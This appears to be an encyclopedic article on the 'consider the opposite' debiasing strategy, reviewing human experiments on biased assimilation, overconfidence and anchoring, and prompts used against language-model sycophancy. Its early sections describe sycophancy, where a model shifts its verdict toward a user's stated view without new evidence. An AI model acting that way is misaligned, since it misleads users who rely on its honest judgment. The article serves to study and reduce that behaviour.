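# The "consider the opposite" debiasing strategy in people and in language models

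## What the strategy asks for, and which errors it is meant to correct

"Consider the opposite" is a strategy for debiasing, or reducing systematic errors in judgment. Before settling on an answer, people imagine the evidence or the answer coming out the other way, or look for reasons why their first answer may be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the strategy under that name in *Considering the opposite*, with experiments on how people weigh evidence about their own opinions. Since 2025, researchers have given similar instructions to language models, hoping to stop the models' answers from following the user's opinions and wording.

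A consider-the-opposite instruction asks a person or model to think through how they would judge if the evidence, premise or answer were reversed, or to give reasons why their first answer may be wrong. Researchers often compare it with a be-unbiased instruction, which asks for a fair, objective or "not sycophantic" judgment without saying how to reach one. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) make a matching distinction between raising people's motivation to be unbiased and changing how they work through the judgment. Telling a parole board to be fair can at most raise its motivation. Axt and To suggest giving the members the task of saying why the opposite decision might be appropriate.

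### Errors in human judgment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, a manager who thinks a new employee is careless will notice every typing error and overlook the reports without errors. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that the term usually refers to something people do unwittingly. A defence lawyer, by contrast, gathers one-sided evidence knowingly. Nickerson distinguishes a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they favour a hypothesis even though they have nothing to gain from it being true.

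Biased assimilation is a narrower error, in which people rate evidence of the same quality as stronger when it supports their own view. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, describe people with strong opinions who accept evidence for their view at face value and examine evidence against it critically. For instance, a parent who dislikes homework calls a study well designed when it finds no benefit, but criticizes the same design when it finds one. If opposing groups both treat the same mixed evidence this way, they may move further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

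Two further errors don't require a prior opinion. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. For example, a buyer who has read an asking price of $600,000 values a house more highly than a buyer who has read $450,000 for the same house. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman treated adjustment from an anchor as a mental shortcut that usually serves people well but sometimes misleads them in a predictable direction.

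A framing effect is a change of answer caused by wording alone. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease threatens 600 people, and a health programme will leave 200 of them alive for certain. One version of the problem gives the number who will be saved (200), and the other gives the number who will die (400). Someone who chooses the programme over an alternative in the first version, but chooses the same alternative over the programme in the second, shows a framing effect.

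Perspective-taking means imagining a situation as another person sees it, as when a teacher rereads a worksheet as a child who missed the lesson would. It is meant to correct egocentric bias, which *Secret of the Masters*, a study of young chess players, defines as overestimating how similar other people's experiences are to one's own. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, a randomised trial on detecting distress in parents of children with cancer, takes from the psychologist Daniel Batson a distinction between imagining oneself in the other person's place and imagining what that person, who may be quite unlike oneself, thinks and feels there.

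### How a language model produces an answer, and what sycophancy is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict text in passages from an enormous collection of writing. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

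The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing. It contains the user's message, any earlier conversation and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The model's answer continues this text, so a loaded adjective in the prompt can change which answers are likely, just as a fact can.

Training a model only to predict text produces a system that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers also tune it on human preferences. In a common version of the method, people pick which of two answers to the same prompt they like better. A second network learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly, and further training shifts the model toward answers that score well. Hills (2025) notes in *Could you be wrong* that one explicit aim of this stage is output that people prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is accurate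 or because it takes their side, and a single score does not separate these reasons.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer toward the user's stated view or interest without new evidence. Researchers use the word for a pattern in the outputs and need not assume that the model has a motive. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) point out in *SWAY* that the definition is causal, meaning that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. One agreeable answer is therefore not enough to show sycophancy, because the user may be right. A change of answer is sycophantic if the model revises its verdict because the user writes "I'm certain", but not if it does so in response to new evidence, such as a relevant document the user supplies.

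A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the answer depends partly on the written steps. A prompt can request these steps, and many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they produce a long reasoning trace before answering. Hills gives written reasoning a large role. He argues that a model's training data contain plenty of counter-arguments and contrary evidence, but ordinary prompts tend to draw out the stereotyped answer, and the model can evaluate a consideration only once the user or the model has put it into words.

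### One quarrel, three instructions

Suppose a man writes: "My sister ambushed me at Mum's birthday dinner and demanded I pay back a loan in front of everyone. She always has to make a scene. I kept my dignity and left. I wasn't wrong to leave, was I?" Bhalla and Gligorić use similar real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The only agreed facts are that a sister asked for the repayment of a loan at a family dinner and that her brother left. The rest of his message favours him in three ways. The words "ambushed", "demanded" and "kept my dignity" frame the events from his side. The last sentence states the verdict he hopes for. Because he is a party to the quarrel, a judge who wants to please him would know which side to take even without that sentence.

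Now give the case to two judges, a friend of the man and a language model. The instructions might run as follows.

| Instruction | For the friend | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Be unbiased | "Be as fair and objective as you can about who was in the wrong." | "Be objective. Do not be sycophantic." |
| Consider the opposite | "Suppose he had asked for the money and she had walked out. Would you judge the walking out in the same way? Then say why your first verdict may be wrong." | "Work out what you would answer if the user had given the same facts and suggested that he was in the wrong. Then say why your first verdict may be wrong." |
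| Take the other party's perspective | "Imagine the dinner as his sister lived through it. What did she think and feel? Then decide." | "Describe the dinner as the user's sister would have experienced it. Then give your verdict." |

An instruction to be unbiased gives people a goal but no method. Someone judging a friend's behavior may already feel fair and see nothing to correct. If they suspect that loyalty is affecting their judgment, they have to guess how much to adjust for it. They may adjust too much and blame the friend for something they would excuse in a stranger. Psychologists call this over-correction, because the adjustment pushes the judgment past neutral into the opposite bias. Telling a language model "do not be sycophantic" has the same problem, since it doesn't indicate what the model would have answered without the user's influence.

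Considering the opposite gives the judge two verdicts to compare. If a friend excuses a brother for leaving but would have blamed his sister for it, the difference comes from who left. If a model's verdict flips when the user's suggestion flips, the suggestion is causing the change. The comparison reveals such discrepancies, but the judge still has to decide what to do about them.

The request for contrary reasons has a different effect, which is to direct attention to how probable the evidence would be if the first verdict were wrong. In Nickerson's discussion of evidence, how far an observation D supports a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. People often consider only the numerator. Suppose H is "the sister wanted to humiliate him"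 and D is "she raised the loan at dinner", and that a sister bent on humiliation would do this with probability 0.9. If the two meet only at family dinners, a sister who merely wanted her money might also raise it there, with probability 0.6. The ratio is then 1.5, so a judge who began at even odds should end up 60 per cent confident that she wanted to humiliate him.

Perspective-taking changes the viewpoint but leaves the facts and the user's suggestion as they are. It can bring in material that the other two instructions would not call for, such as the sister's embarrassment at having to ask, or her memory of earlier requests. But the judge has to supply this material. The message does not show whether she had asked before in private, and a judge who vividly imagines her evening may invent an answer. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) similarly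 separates perspective-taking from considering the opposite. It lists changing a self-centred viewpoint under perspective, and places considering the opposite beside techniques that draw attention to alternative outcomes.

Wording matters a good deal within each row of the table. The model's consider-the-opposite instruction reverses the man's suggested verdict but leaves the word "ambushed" in place, so it targets sycophancy directly and the framing only indirectly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a different kind of prompt, which asks the model to estimate what it would answer if it did not know which party was the user. The model imagines lacking information and does not reverse anything. This also differs from blinding, which removes the biasing information before the judge sees it, because a judge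 who has already read the man's message can only pretend not to have read it.

Researchers can also spell out the procedure for a model as a chain of thought. Bhalla and Gligorić use five steps, written for yes-or-no debate questions. For the quarrel, the model would first state what the user suggests (he was right to leave), then what the answer would be under the opposite suggestion. It would then reason from general knowledge about loans and family dinners, state its answer with the user's assumption set aside, and give a final verdict after weighing both possibilities.

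### From Bacon to the prompt

Lord, Lepper and Preston credit the underlying observation to the English philosopher Francis Bacon. Bacon wrote in *The new Organon* (1620) that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else to support it and neglects or explains away contrary instances, even when they are more numerous. In his example, a man in a temple is shown a picture of people who made vows to the gods and survived a shipwreck. Asked whether he now admits the gods' power, the man considers the opposite by asking about the evidence the picture leaves out: "where are they painted that were drowned after their vows?"

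Nickerson quotes the passage as an early account of motivated bias. The same aphorism also covers the unmotivated form, because Bacon adds that affirmative instances move people more than negative ones even when they take no delight in the belief. He thought people should give more weight to negative instances, because these have greater force in establishing a true axiom.

Psychologists turned the remark into a procedure about three and a half centuries later. Hirt and Markman (1995) report in *Multiple Explanation* that Slovic and Fischhoff used it in 1977 against hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along, and that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used it in 1980 against overconfidence, both before the 1984 paper. People in these tasks had to make a case for the outcome they had not been thinking about. In July 2025, Hills applied the idea to chatbots by asking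 ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" after it had answered. In April 2026, Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider the opposite of the user's premise before giving a final answer.

That last step changed whose belief is being questioned, as well as the timing. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to consider the opposite of what they themselves believed. In the sycophancy prompts, the belief is the user's, and the model may have no settled view of the quarrel until it starts to write. The friend in the example is closer to the people in the 1984 study, because a friend may already favor one side. Nickerson quotes the psychologist Thurstone, who remarked in 1924 that people weigh a dispute between strangers intelligently but lose the ability to see the other side once friends or relatives are involved.

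The same instruction might correct the same error in people and in models if both fail to use contrary evidence available to them. It should then also improve a model's answers when no user has expressed an opinion. If the instruction instead works in models by offsetting the influence of the user's wording, it should help only when that wording favors an answer. On a neutrally worded question, it could have no effect or push the answer in the opposite direction.

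## Experiments on how people weigh evidence about their own opinions

In 1979, before anyone had tested considering the opposite as a remedy, Lord, Ross and Lepper published an experiment on one of the biases it was meant to correct. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting research on whether it deters murder. The researchers predicted that each side would rate the research supporting its own view more highly (biased assimilation) and that the two sides' opinions would move further apart (attitude polarization). Their data appeared to show both. Later work has confirmed the difference in ratings but cast serious doubt on the polarization, which limits what the 1984 experiments on considering the opposite can show.

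### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class. The students said whether they favoured capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the relevant research supported their view. The researchers then picked 24 proponents and 24 opponents whose answers were consistent and showed strong belief. The results therefore describe people with firm opinions, about a third of the class.

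The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) later repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, and their online appendix describes the original procedure. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared places with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which conclusion and which method came first, so that neither conclusion was always paired with the same method.

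Guess and Coppock modelled their materials closely on the originals, so the materials show roughly what the students saw. In one report, two fictitious researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states, only one of which has the death penalty in each pair. The murder rate is higher in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. Critics complain that another ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers respond with a new set of comparisons, and seven out of ten show the same pattern. A reader who dislikes this conclusion can object that ten pairs are not many and that states with more murders may be more likely to adopt the death penalty, while a reader who likes it can point to the second set of comparisons.

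The students first saw a card with only the study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from -8 to 8. Another card described the method and the criticisms. They then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, again from -8 to 8, and wrote short essays explaining their answers. They rated the change in their views once more, then repeated these steps with the other study.

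On average, proponents rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study at -1.6, a gap of 3.1 points. Opponents rated the pro-deterrence study at -2.1 and the anti-deterrence study at -0.3, a gap of 1.8 points in the other direction, though they scored even the study that supported their view slightly below zero. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed similar gaps, with proponents favoring the pro-deterrence study by 3.2 points and opponents favoring the anti-deterrence study by 2.2.

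After seeing only the results, both groups of students reported that their views had shifted in the direction of the evidence. Proponents said the pro-deterrence result had moved them 1.3 points toward capital punishment, and opponents said it had moved them 0.4 points. For the anti-deterrence result, they reported moving 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it, respectively. But after reading the details and the criticisms, proponents reported that the anti-deterrence study had left them 0.7 points *more* favourable to capital punishment, and opponents reported that the pro-deterrence study had left them 0.9 points less favourable. Over both studies, proponents said they had moved 1.5 points in favour and opponents 1.7 points against.

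Lord, Ross and Lepper attributed this to uneven scrutiny, in which people used the details and criticisms to find faults in the study they disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996) later tested this explanation and found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and judged those arguments weaker.

### The 1984 comparison of two instructions

Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed in 1984 that people fall into this bias and several others because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. On this account, a proponent can criticize the unwelcome study in good faith, because it doesn't occur to her that she would have excused the same flaws if the study had supported her view. Asking her to be fair should therefore have little effect.

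Two experiments, with 150 participants in all, tested the consider-the-opposite strategy. One revisited biased assimilation of evidence on social issues. In the be-unbiased condition, participants were asked to be as objective as possible and to think of themselves as judges or jurors weighing all of the evidence impartially. In the consider-the-opposite condition, they were asked to check at each step whether they would have given the same high or low rating if exactly the same study had produced results on the other side of the issue.

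The other experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality. Suppose someone wants to know whether a stranger is outgoing. If they ask only what the stranger enjoys about parties, even a shy person will be able to name something, and so will seem outgoing. Considering the opposite here means asking questions that shy and outgoing people would answer differently, such as whether they often prefer an evening alone.

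Besides giving the explicit instruction, Lord, Lepper and Preston used materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. For instance, a description of a typical shy person could remind someone of the alternative without telling them to do anything. This matters because an explicit instruction also hints at the behaviour the researcher hopes to see, which psychologists call a demand. If people changed their answers only to oblige the researcher, materials without an instruction should have little effect.

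In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. Lord, Lepper and Preston describe the be-unbiased instruction as the more "demand-laden" of the two, so a wish to please the researcher should have made it more effective.

I am inclined to accept this argument only in part.

The consider-the-opposite instruction describes almost exactly the comparison that the researchers later measured, so participants who wanted to please them would know to even out their two ratings. The be-unbiased instruction gave no such guidance. The results from the salient materials are harder to explain this way.

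It is also unclear how people think when they follow the instruction. Axt and To describe two ways it could work without people using the evidence any better. People may split the difference between two opposing possibilities, or thinking up alternatives may make them feel less certain, so that they give ratings closer to the middle of the scale. In 1979, proponents on average rated the quality of the two studies 1.5 and -1.6. If they had split the difference, both ratings would have been about zero and the bias would have disappeared from the data, even though they hadn't looked at either study more carefully. A test could tell these explanations apart by making one study plainly better than the other. Careful readers would still rate the better study higher, whichever side it favoured, while people who split the difference would not.

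Neither 1984 experiment appears to have a published direct replication. The claim that considering the opposite makes people weigh evidence about their own opinions more evenly therefore rests largely on one paper with a modest sample.

### What happens with a control group

The 1979 experiment has done better in this respect. In 2014, Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment on capital punishment with online participants. Of these, 118 (50 proponents and 68 opponents) read the same mixture of evidence as the Stanford students. The table gives each group's average rating of the pro-deterrence study minus its average rating of the anti-deterrence study.

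| Group and question | Lord, Ross and Lepper | Guess and Coppock |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents: how well conducted | 3.1 | 3.24 |
| Proponents: how convincing | 3.2 | 4.10 |
| Opponents: how well conducted | -1.8 | -2.81 |
| Opponents: how convincing | -2.2 | -2.22 |

The two studies agree closely even though they were done 35 years apart, one with students and the other with online workers. Biased assimilation also occurs on other topics. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014) reports an experiment in which 662 people read one study that found an effect of violent video games and one that found none. Believers in the effect rated the quality of the study that found it 4.71 and the other 3.21, while sceptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15.

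Guess and Coppock's participants also reported moving apart, by nearly twice as much as the Stanford students. At the end, proponents said they had moved 2.58 points toward capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 3.06 points against it. In 1979, both groups had at first reported moving in the direction of each result when shown it without details, but in 2014 opponents reported moving slightly against capital punishment even after the pro-deterrence result.

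The 1979 results do not show that reading the evidence drove the two sides apart. All 48 students read both studies, so there was no comparison group to show how their views would have changed without the evidence. The students also had to report their own change in opinion, and someone who firmly supports the death penalty may answer "how has your view changed?" by restating which side she is on.

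Several earlier replications measured people's attitudes before and after they saw the evidence and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, none of these replications found attitude polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish people who move from a moderate to an extreme position from people who start out neutral and settle on a view. They conclude, however, that mixed evidence does cause moves to an extreme position, but infrequently. They also argue that thinking about the topic may be enough to cause such changes. If so, the before-and-after difference includes changes that would have happened without the evidence.

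To isolate the effect of evidence, Guess and Coppock compare the attitude a person would express after reading it with the attitude the same person would express without it. For evidence against a policy, the effect is

τ(neg) = Y(neg) − Y(control),

where Y is the person's support for the policy. If τ(neg) is above zero, evidence against the policy has made the person support it more, which they call backlash. The same goes for evidence in favour that lowers support. No one can observe a person both with and without the evidence, but researchers can assign people to the two conditions at random and compare averages. If they do this separately for proponents and opponents, backlash on either side should show up as an average effect with the wrong sign.

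In the capital punishment experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly gave people two reports with evidence for deterrence, two with evidence against it, one of each, or a combination that included reports pointing neither way. They measured support for capital punishment on a seven-point scale before and after. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives corrected figures for 686 participants, including 287 proponents and 395 opponents. Each anti-deterrence report lowered proponents' support by 0.326 points. Each pro-deterrence report raised opponents' support by 0.074 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. Replacing two anti-deterrence reports with two pro-deterrence ones would raise support by 0.682 points among proponents and 0.227 among opponents.

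Both sides' attitudes moved toward the evidence, but the movement was weak among opponents. The results for beliefs about deterrence are clearer. After adjustment for background characteristics, each pro-deterrence report raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.30 points, and each anti-deterrence report lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50 points. Both groups responded more to reports that contradicted their views than to reports that supported them, perhaps partly because people near one end of a scale have little room to move further in that direction.

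A second experiment, on the minimum wage, produced larger shifts in people's policy views. Videos in favour of a higher minimum wage moved its opponents 0.77 points toward supporting it on a seven-point scale, and videos against it moved its supporters 0.48 points away. A third experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when debate on the subject was heated. Guess and Coppock found one hint of backlash, among people who considered gun control unimportant, although theories of backlash suggest it would appear among those who care most. The hint disappeared after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

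Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, reports the same general pattern across 20 survey experiments. On average, a message moved people about 0.21 standard deviations in the direction it supported, and he found no subgroup that moved away from the message. In one experiment he tried to make the setting more contentious, because neutral surveys might not provoke people enough to produce backlash, but people still moved in the direction of the information.

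Polarization is no longer the expected result of giving two sides the same mixed evidence, but there is still some evidence for it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people argued against arguments about affirmative action and gun control that they disagreed with, uncritically accepted those they agreed with, and ended with stronger attitudes, especially if their attitudes were already strong. Some participants chose which side's arguments to read. When people choose their own reading, the two sides see different evidence and can move apart even if each side follows what it reads. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can also hide a minority who move against the evidence.

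This weakens the 1984 finding less than the 1979 one. Lord, Lepper and Preston compared people who had received different instructions, so a difference in how even their ratings were is a real difference between the instructions, whatever people would have thought without the evidence. But it is doubtful that considering the opposite stops evidence from driving people apart. If mixed evidence seldom drives people apart, the instruction has little to prevent. A change in how people describe shifts in their own opinions also need not be a change in what they believe.

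### When a lower rating is reasonable

A separate question is whether people should give even ratings at all. A strong prior belief can be a good reason to distrust a surprising study. If a kitchen scale shows that a loaf of bread weighs 40 kilograms, the sensible conclusion is that the scale is broken.

The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She reads about a new study and thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. To keep things simple, a sound study always finds the truth, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is sound becomes

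(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

If the same study finds deterrence, the 0.1 in this formula becomes 0.9, and the answer is about 0.64. She can therefore judge the study very differently depending on its result without making a mistake.

She should still move toward the evidence. If the death penalty deters murder, only an unsound study can find no deterrent effect, and it will do so half the time, so the probability of that finding is 0.25. If the death penalty does not deter murder, the probability is 0.75. The finding cuts her odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which lowers her confidence from 90 to 75 per cent. A finding of deterrence would have raised it only to about 96 per cent. Guess and Coppock observed a similar pattern, in which people gave uncongenial evidence low ratings but moved further in response to it than to congenial evidence.

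If she reads one study on each side, as in the 1979 experiment, the two findings cancel out and her belief returns to 90 per cent. She thinks the study that supports her view is 60 per cent likely to be sound and the opposing one only 7 per cent likely, but her belief about the death penalty hasn't changed. So people can rationally rate studies in a way that looks biased without their opinions polarizing. She would be making a mistake if she used her prior to dismiss the opposing study and then took the supporting one at face value as new evidence, because she would be counting her prior twice.

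Some theorists go further and defend polarization too. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, to show that the same evidence can rationally push two people further apart if they disagree about more than the main question. Suppose a government office announces that the death penalty works. A supporter trusts the office and thinks it is twice as likely to say this if the death penalty works as if it doesn't. An opponent believes the office praises its policies mostly when they are failing, and thinks the announcement is twice as likely if the death penalty doesn't work. If the supporter starts at 80 per cent and the opponent at 20 per cent, the announcement moves them to about 89 and 11 per cent. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*,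 the same researchers ran simulations and found such cases fairly common among the models they considered. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) apply this kind of defence to the 1979 experiment and argue that its results are consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that these models leave out the predictability of polarization. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* explains that standard Bayesian beliefs have the martingale property, which means that a person's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels she expects to have later. The woman in the example satisfies it. She gives a 70 per cent chance to a finding of deterrence, which would raise her confidence to about 96 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance to the opposite finding, which would lower it to 75, so the average is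 her present 90. If she could foresee that reading a mixed set of studies would leave her more confident, she should already be more confident. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that varying people's background beliefs, as Jern and colleagues do, does not avoid this problem. He thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if one gives up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions.

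For the consider-the-opposite instruction, the ratings matter more than this dispute. Suppose the woman asks herself whether she would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The answer is no, and in the example she is right to rate the two results differently. If she evens out her ratings because the instruction seems to call for it, she will discard relevant information and her judgment will be worse as a result.

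The students in the 1979 experiment were in a somewhat different position because they could read the studies' methods. Whether ten pairs of states are enough for a comparison does not depend on the result. Someone who calls ten pairs too few after an unwelcome result but enough after a welcome one is applying a double standard, and the instruction to consider the opposite is well suited to catching this. A surprising result can still be a reason to suspect a hidden fault, such as an error in the data. A single rating of how well the researchers conducted the study can reflect both the double standard and the sensible doubt, so a smaller gap between the ratings does not show which of them people set aside. Because the studies were invented, they also provided no true answer about the death penalty against which to check anyone's judgment.

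## Experiments on estimates, explanations and training

General-knowledge questions, unlike the invented death-penalty studies, have correct answers, so researchers can use them to test whether considering the opposite makes people more accurate. Other experiments create a bias on purpose, for instance by mentioning a price, and measure how much of it the strategy removes. The results are mostly encouraging, but they depend heavily on which alternative people consider and how hard they find it to think of reasons.

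### Confidence in one's own answers

People tend to be surer of their answers than they should be. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they favour and neglect other evidence. They gave 73 paid volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and wrote down the probability that it was correct, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was.

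One measure of overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the proportion of correct answers. A second measure, the calibration score, compares the two at each level of confidence:

C = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − cₖ)²

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number of answers assigned probability pₖ, and cₖ is the proportion of those that were correct. A perfect score is 0. Someone who assigns 0.9 to every answer and is right 75 per cent of the time scores 0.0225.

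The first row of the table comes from this experiment, and the other rows come from a second one.

| What people wrote down | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration without reasons | Calibration with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
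| One reason against their answer | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing out all the reasons reduced overconfidence by 0.063. Of this, 0.023 came from lower confidence and 0.040 from a higher proportion of correct answers, although that rise could have been due to chance. The improvement might be due to practice, because everyone answered the ordinary questions first, or to the extra effort.

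The second experiment, with 200 volunteers, addressed both possible explanations, effort and practice. Volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. If effort were enough, writing a supporting reason should have helped too, but it made almost no difference, presumably because people already had such reasons in mind. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because calibration did not improve steadily from one set of questions to the next.

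Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contrary reasons help, but their figures do not firmly support this. Calibration improved by 0.006 both among people who wrote a contrary reason and among people who wrote one contrary and one supporting reason, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the first group. Overconfidence also fell in both groups, but not significantly.

People also found contrary reasons hard to write. Eleven of the 66 people in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included. People who wrote one reason of each kind often used the contrary reason merely to qualify the supporting one. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers had another 44 volunteers write a reason for each answer before choosing between them. Calibration did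 not improve.

In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons people wrote in its favour, with a correlation of 0.56, but had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons they wrote against it. So people who had just written down contrary evidence did not seem to weigh it question by question. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to find such reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence than others.

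If the strategy works by lowering confidence in general, it helps only people who are overconfident to begin with, and it would make people who are already too cautious less accurate. Better calibration would also not prove that people had reasoned better about each question.

Even so, the instruction does more than encourage people to try harder. Koriat and colleagues describe earlier research in which telling people to work harder, or warning them about hindsight bias, did not reduce the bias. They report that it fell greatly when people had to explain the outcome that did not happen, as in Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 study.

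### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

Many real questions have more than two possible answers. Hirt and Markman used some of these to test whether people need to consider the exact opposite or whether another alternative also works. They studied the explanation bias, which is the tendency to find an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen.

In their first study, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose answers to a test were evenly split between risky and cautious choices. Some students then explained why risk-taking might make someone a better firefighter. Others explained why it might make someone worse, or why it might not matter. Other groups explained two of these possibilities in turn. Finally, the students rated the relationship between risk-taking and being a good firefighter from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive),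 with 7 meaning no relationship.

Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24. Explaining the positive relationship raised the average to 10.12, and explaining the negative one lowered it to 5.87. Groups that explained two possibilities averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, whichever two they explained, so a second explanation brought ratings back to about what they would have been without any.

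These figures also address the concern that people in the 1984 experiments might have chosen a midpoint between two possibilities or simply felt less certain. A student who chose a midpoint between "positive" and "no relationship" should have given a higher rating than one who chose a midpoint between "negative" and "no relationship", but the ratings did not differ in this way. Students also did not move to the middle of the scale. Their ratings stayed above 7, and they were as confident as everyone else. Neither explanation accounts for the result, at least in this task.

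Hirt and Markman propose that explaining a second outcome reminds people that the question is still open, so they think of further possibilities on their own. When students in the first study justified their ratings, those who had explained two relationships were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had explained.

In a second study, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two fictional high-school football teams. Students who explained why one team might win by a wide margin favoured that team in their predictions, but those who then also explained why it might win narrowly did not. The facts this second group remembered still favoured the team, so people could make a balanced prediction without having a balanced set of facts in mind.

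Part of this effect may have come from a reminder rather than from the second explanation itself. Before students gave the second explanation, the researchers reminded them that the result of the match was not yet known. Students who gave only one explanation did mathematics problems instead and did not get this reminder.

The third study suggests that not every second explanation reduces bias. In 1993, 115 people who knew a good deal about baseball read about the seven teams in one division of Major League Baseball. Most of them then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these also explained how another team might. All 115 estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

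| What people explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team, and people who gave no explanation expected them to finish last. Explaining how the Marlins might win did not remove the bias, but explaining how the Cardinals or the Cubs might win did, because people found it believable that those teams could win.

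So an alternative has to be plausible, but it does not have to be the opposite. When a question has several possible answers, people can consider any plausible alternative. If there are only two answers and the second is far-fetched, considering the opposite may do little to reduce bias.

The researchers had created this bias only a few minutes earlier by asking baseball fans to explain an Expos win, so the fans had little reason to defend the idea. The students with strong views on capital punishment had held them for much longer, and the Expos result does not show that a second explanation would reduce bias in those students.

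### A second-hand car and a suggested price

Anchoring is a good test of the strategy because other remedies have done badly against it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that earlier researchers had failed to reduce the effect by offering a prize for the best estimate, warning people about the anchor, or even telling them in which direction it would pull them.

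Mussweiler and colleagues tested asking people for reasons instead. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and asked whether a small dent was still worth fixing. He gave the car's age and mileage, then told half of them he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and the other half about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one.

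Each expert said whether the suggested price was too high or too low and then gave an estimate. Before estimating, half of them also heard that a friend of the experimenter thought the price was too high (if it was 5,000 marks) or too low (if it was 2,800 marks), and had to give reasons against that price. The table shows the average estimates in marks.

| Suggested price | No reasons | Reasons against the price |
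|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

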